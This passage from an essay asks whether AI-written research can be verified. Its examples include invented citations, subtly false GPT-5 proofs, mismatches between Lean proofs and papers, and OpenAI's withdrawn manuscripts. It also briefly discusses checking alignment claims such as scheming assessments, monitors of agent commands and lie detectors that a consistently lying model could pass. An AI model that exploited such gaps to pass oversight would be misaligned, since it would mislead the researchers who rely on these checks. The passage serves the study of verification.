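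These are unmeasured impressions from people who read a lot of posts. Even a count of rejected posts would be weak evidence about errors, because a detector measures how somebody wrote a post, not whether it is right.

arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, has also tightened its rules. It began requiring first-time contributors to get an endorsement from an established author, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. In May 2026, as 404 Media reported, the chair of its computer science section announced a one-year ban for authors who submit obviously unchecked AI output. CERN Courier (2026) quotes the threshold as "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist or a leftover note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that it may be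 impossible to enforce on so many papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

SocArXiv, a similar archive for the social sciences, went further. Cohen (2026), its director, writes that it turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, partly to relieve its moderators.

AI has made it easier to write papers than to screen them, as skeptics expected. But arXiv's ban mainly catches obvious carelessness, and a paper with real references and a subtly wrong conclusion would very probably get through.

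### Invented references at major conferences

Invented references are unusually easy to count because the only thing to check is whether the cited paper exists. GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI text, scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and confirmed 100 invented references in 51 of them, about 1%. At least three reviewers had evaluated each of those 51 papers.

Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) found in *Phantom References* that about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS 2025 had at least two references that were probably invented, a higher rate than GPTZero's. They also counted references that gave substantially wrong author lists for real papers, and they required less certainty than GPTZero did for "confirmed", which may explain much of the difference.

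Invented references are becoming more common in research on language processing. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with invented references at the field's main conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 30 invented references in 14 papers on computing education, but most of the suspicious references it found were ordinary mistakes or harmless variants.

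Peer review misses invented references that a program can find cheaply. Russinovich and colleagues' program cost about four cents per paper in one large scan. At that rate, checking GPTZero's whole sample would cost about $200. But an invented reference doesn't show that a paper's results are wrong, or that AI wrote more than the bibliography. The check is cheap only because people can say exactly what counts as an error, which they often can't do in alignment research.

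At least one paper written entirely by AI has passed peer review. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three such papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. One scored well enough for acceptance. Sakana withdrew it as planned and said that none of the three met its own standard for the main conference. The paper may have been about as good as the workshop reviewers thought, so its score doesn't show that AI fooled them.

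### False proofs that looked right

In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) tested AI on mathematics they could judge themselves. They gave GPT-5 five new problems about submodular functions, which describe things that add less value the more of them you have, as a second umbrella is worth less than the first. They thought a strong student could solve each problem within a day. For each one, they gave GPT-5 one or two relevant papers but not the answer they had in mind.

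It produced nearly correct proofs for three of the problems. On one of these, its answer differed from their conjecture, which they then checked and found to be false.

The proofs for the other two were wrong, although they "initially appeared plausible and even convincing". Feldman and Karbasi found deep flaws only when they examined the details. This is the kind of error Wentworth predicted, in the subject he thought was easiest to check. But the two experts caught both errors, and GPT-5 is much weaker at mathematics than the models of late 2026.

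Two failures in five attempts are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. Feldman and Karbasi say they kept the test small and tried only one model because checking the proofs took so much time.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its checker confirms that every step of a proof follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. An author can mark a gap with the word "sorry", and Lean reports that the proof is incomplete. If a proof passes the check with no gaps and no added axioms, people can be extremely confident that the formal statement is true, even if no human could follow the argument.

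People who use Lean to check a proof still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If somebody carelessly defined "prime" so that every odd number counted as one, the proof would take one line, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept the proof, which would be valid for that definition but wouldn't prove Goldbach's conjecture.

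This is still much less work than checking the whole argument. A reader has to study only the statement and its definitions, which might take up a page, and can leave the computer to check hundreds of pages of proof.

A Lean proof doesn't show that an accompanying written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this with school algebra in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but when x is 0, the expression equals 1 and this product equals −1. They asked the model to write the argument in Lean. It used the correct factors instead, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result.

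Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a much more important proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. It published a paper and a Lean version of the proof. In one step, the bound stated in the paper uses four extra derivatives, but the Lean proof needs five, so it establishes a weaker result. In another step, the paper and the Lean proof give different bounds and different arguments for them.

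They don't claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch matters mostly to mathematicians who want to learn from the paper or reuse its intermediate results, which Lean hasn't verified.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithfully translating mathematical prose into formal language is, in general, harder than the halting problem. But as with Wentworth's halting example, a reader who can't tell whether a translation is faithful can ask for a clearer text.

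### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI had already published ten results by an early version of Astra in August 2026, all with Lean proofs. Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean doesn't check whether an idea is new, however, and Scientific American reported that within days, experts who read the nearly 250-page manuscript found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly crediting them.

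On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the rest could contain errors.

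Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three on 7 October. It also revised 14 others, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting claims. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the problems, while Infobae credits experts with detecting the sign error.

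Independent mathematicians gave mixed and mostly provisional verdicts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and thought seven were relevant. Only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expected some errors, possibly serious.

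Some of the manuscripts were too badly written to convince readers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read a solution to one of his favourite problems. He told her that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". If that proof is correct, the policy of rejecting whatever reviewers can't follow would have meant rejecting a good result. A Lean proof would let him trust the result without understanding the argument.

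So far, the strongest confirmation of AI-written mathematics has come from proof-checking software. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Three independently written checking programs accepted Anthropic's proof, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, though nobody had publicly documented a full review by human mathematicians. Comparing the statements of the two formal proofs can also help catch a careless definition, because both companies would have had to make the same mistake for it to go unnoticed.

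### A verified theorem can still be oversold

On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. Proving this is part of another famous open problem. A committee of five physicists kept the 1,147-page proof secret for about a month while they examined it.

After the release, Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objected in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the committee's assessments of the main result mostly checked whether the Lean code agreed with the written claims. He also disputed claims that the result solves half of the prize problem. OpenAI had described another part of the work as completing the Standard Model, physicists' main theory of particles, but Woit pointed out that it doesn't include the Higgs field, an essential part of that theory.

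Woit is one critic writing soon after the release, and other physicists may disagree. If he is right, the announcement could be badly misleading even if the Lean code is flawless. An AI company could make the same mistake in a safety assessment by proving a precise theorem about a model and then describing the theorem as proof that the model is safe.

### How many errors, and how long they last

The public record contains several quick corrections:

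| Claim | Problem | Time until somebody reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions to ten open Erdős problems, October 2025 | Other researchers had already published them | Almost immediately |
| Ten new results, August 2026 | Two used earlier ideas without proper credit | Days |
| Navier–Stokes proof, September 2026 | The Lean proof doesn't match the paper | Four weeks |
| 722 manuscripts, October 2026 | A sign error invalidated three | One day |

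OpenAI staff made the first of these mistakes. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had usefully found old papers, but the staff misunderstood what "open" meant on a website that lists the problems.

The table makes correction look faster than it is, because it can include only errors that somebody has found. An error that takes ten years to find won't appear in it until the 2030s. In human mathematics, for example, Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

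The withdrawals are no better as an estimate of the error rate, because most of the manuscripts may not have had a careful reader yet. Three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, or 0.4%, and adding the 14 that were revised raises the figure to 2.4%. If 5% of the manuscripts, or 36, contained a fatal error, experts who carefully read a tenth of the manuscripts in the first few days and caught every error would have found three or four, about as many as were withdrawn.

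Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, takes a more optimistic view in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). He argues that the model's own checking must be pretty good, because otherwise the many mathematicians who would love to find a mistake would have found a lot more by now. He also notes that the withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs. His argument is reasonable for the famous results, which attract the most readers, and will become stronger if those results survive another year. It was weak in the first week, and it barely applies to obscure results that few people can or want to read.

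A better estimate would require mathematicians to check a random sample of the manuscripts without Lean proofs. If they read 60 carefully and found no fatal errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of these manuscripts contained a fatal error they could recognise.

Two groups could estimate how many errors they had missed by checking the same sample separately, a method biologists use to count fish. If one group found ten errors, the other found eight, and four were on both lists, the estimated total would be 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. The groups would have found 14 between them and missed about six. But the method assumes that the groups find errors independently. If both tend to notice the same easy ones, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. It would fall furthest short for errors that hardly anyone can see, which are the ones that worry skeptics most.

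### How much alignment research a computer could check

Some alignment research is already mathematics. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate is a theorem, so somebody could write it in Lean. Lean could also verify facts about ordinary software, for example that an agent's commands can't run until a monitor approves them, or that a scoring script calculates PGR correctly.

Proofs about an AI model itself are harder. A model is a fixed calculation, so the claim that it will never print a particular password in response to any message under 1,000 characters is precise. But there are far too many possible messages to test, so a proof would need a way to reason about the model's billions of weights without checking every message.

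Honesty is even harder to formalize, because someone first has to define a lie. If the definition used MASK's rule, which looks for contradictions, a model that told the same lie every time would pass, and Lean would accept a proof that it never lies. This is the same kind of mistake as in the Goldbach example, but mathematicians agree on what a prime is and would notice that one immediately.

Most alignment research consists of experiments, which the proof assistant Lean can't check. Lean can confirm that a percentage follows from the recorded data, but not that the data came from the right model or that the test measures what its designers intended.

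Lean could verify the arithmetic in a safety assessment. In the earlier example of ten studies, a developer could use it to prove that ten passes make scheming very unlikely if the studies are independent. Lean would accept the proof even if the studies all shared a doubtful assumption. But the developer would have to state independence as a condition, and a reviewer could then ask whether it was true.

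Formal proof could therefore make parts of alignment research much more reliable, especially the theory and the software that monitors AI agents. These parts are probably a small share of the field today. AI may enlarge that share by proposing precise definitions of concepts like honesty and deception, but people would still have to make the fuzzy judgment of whether the definitions were right.
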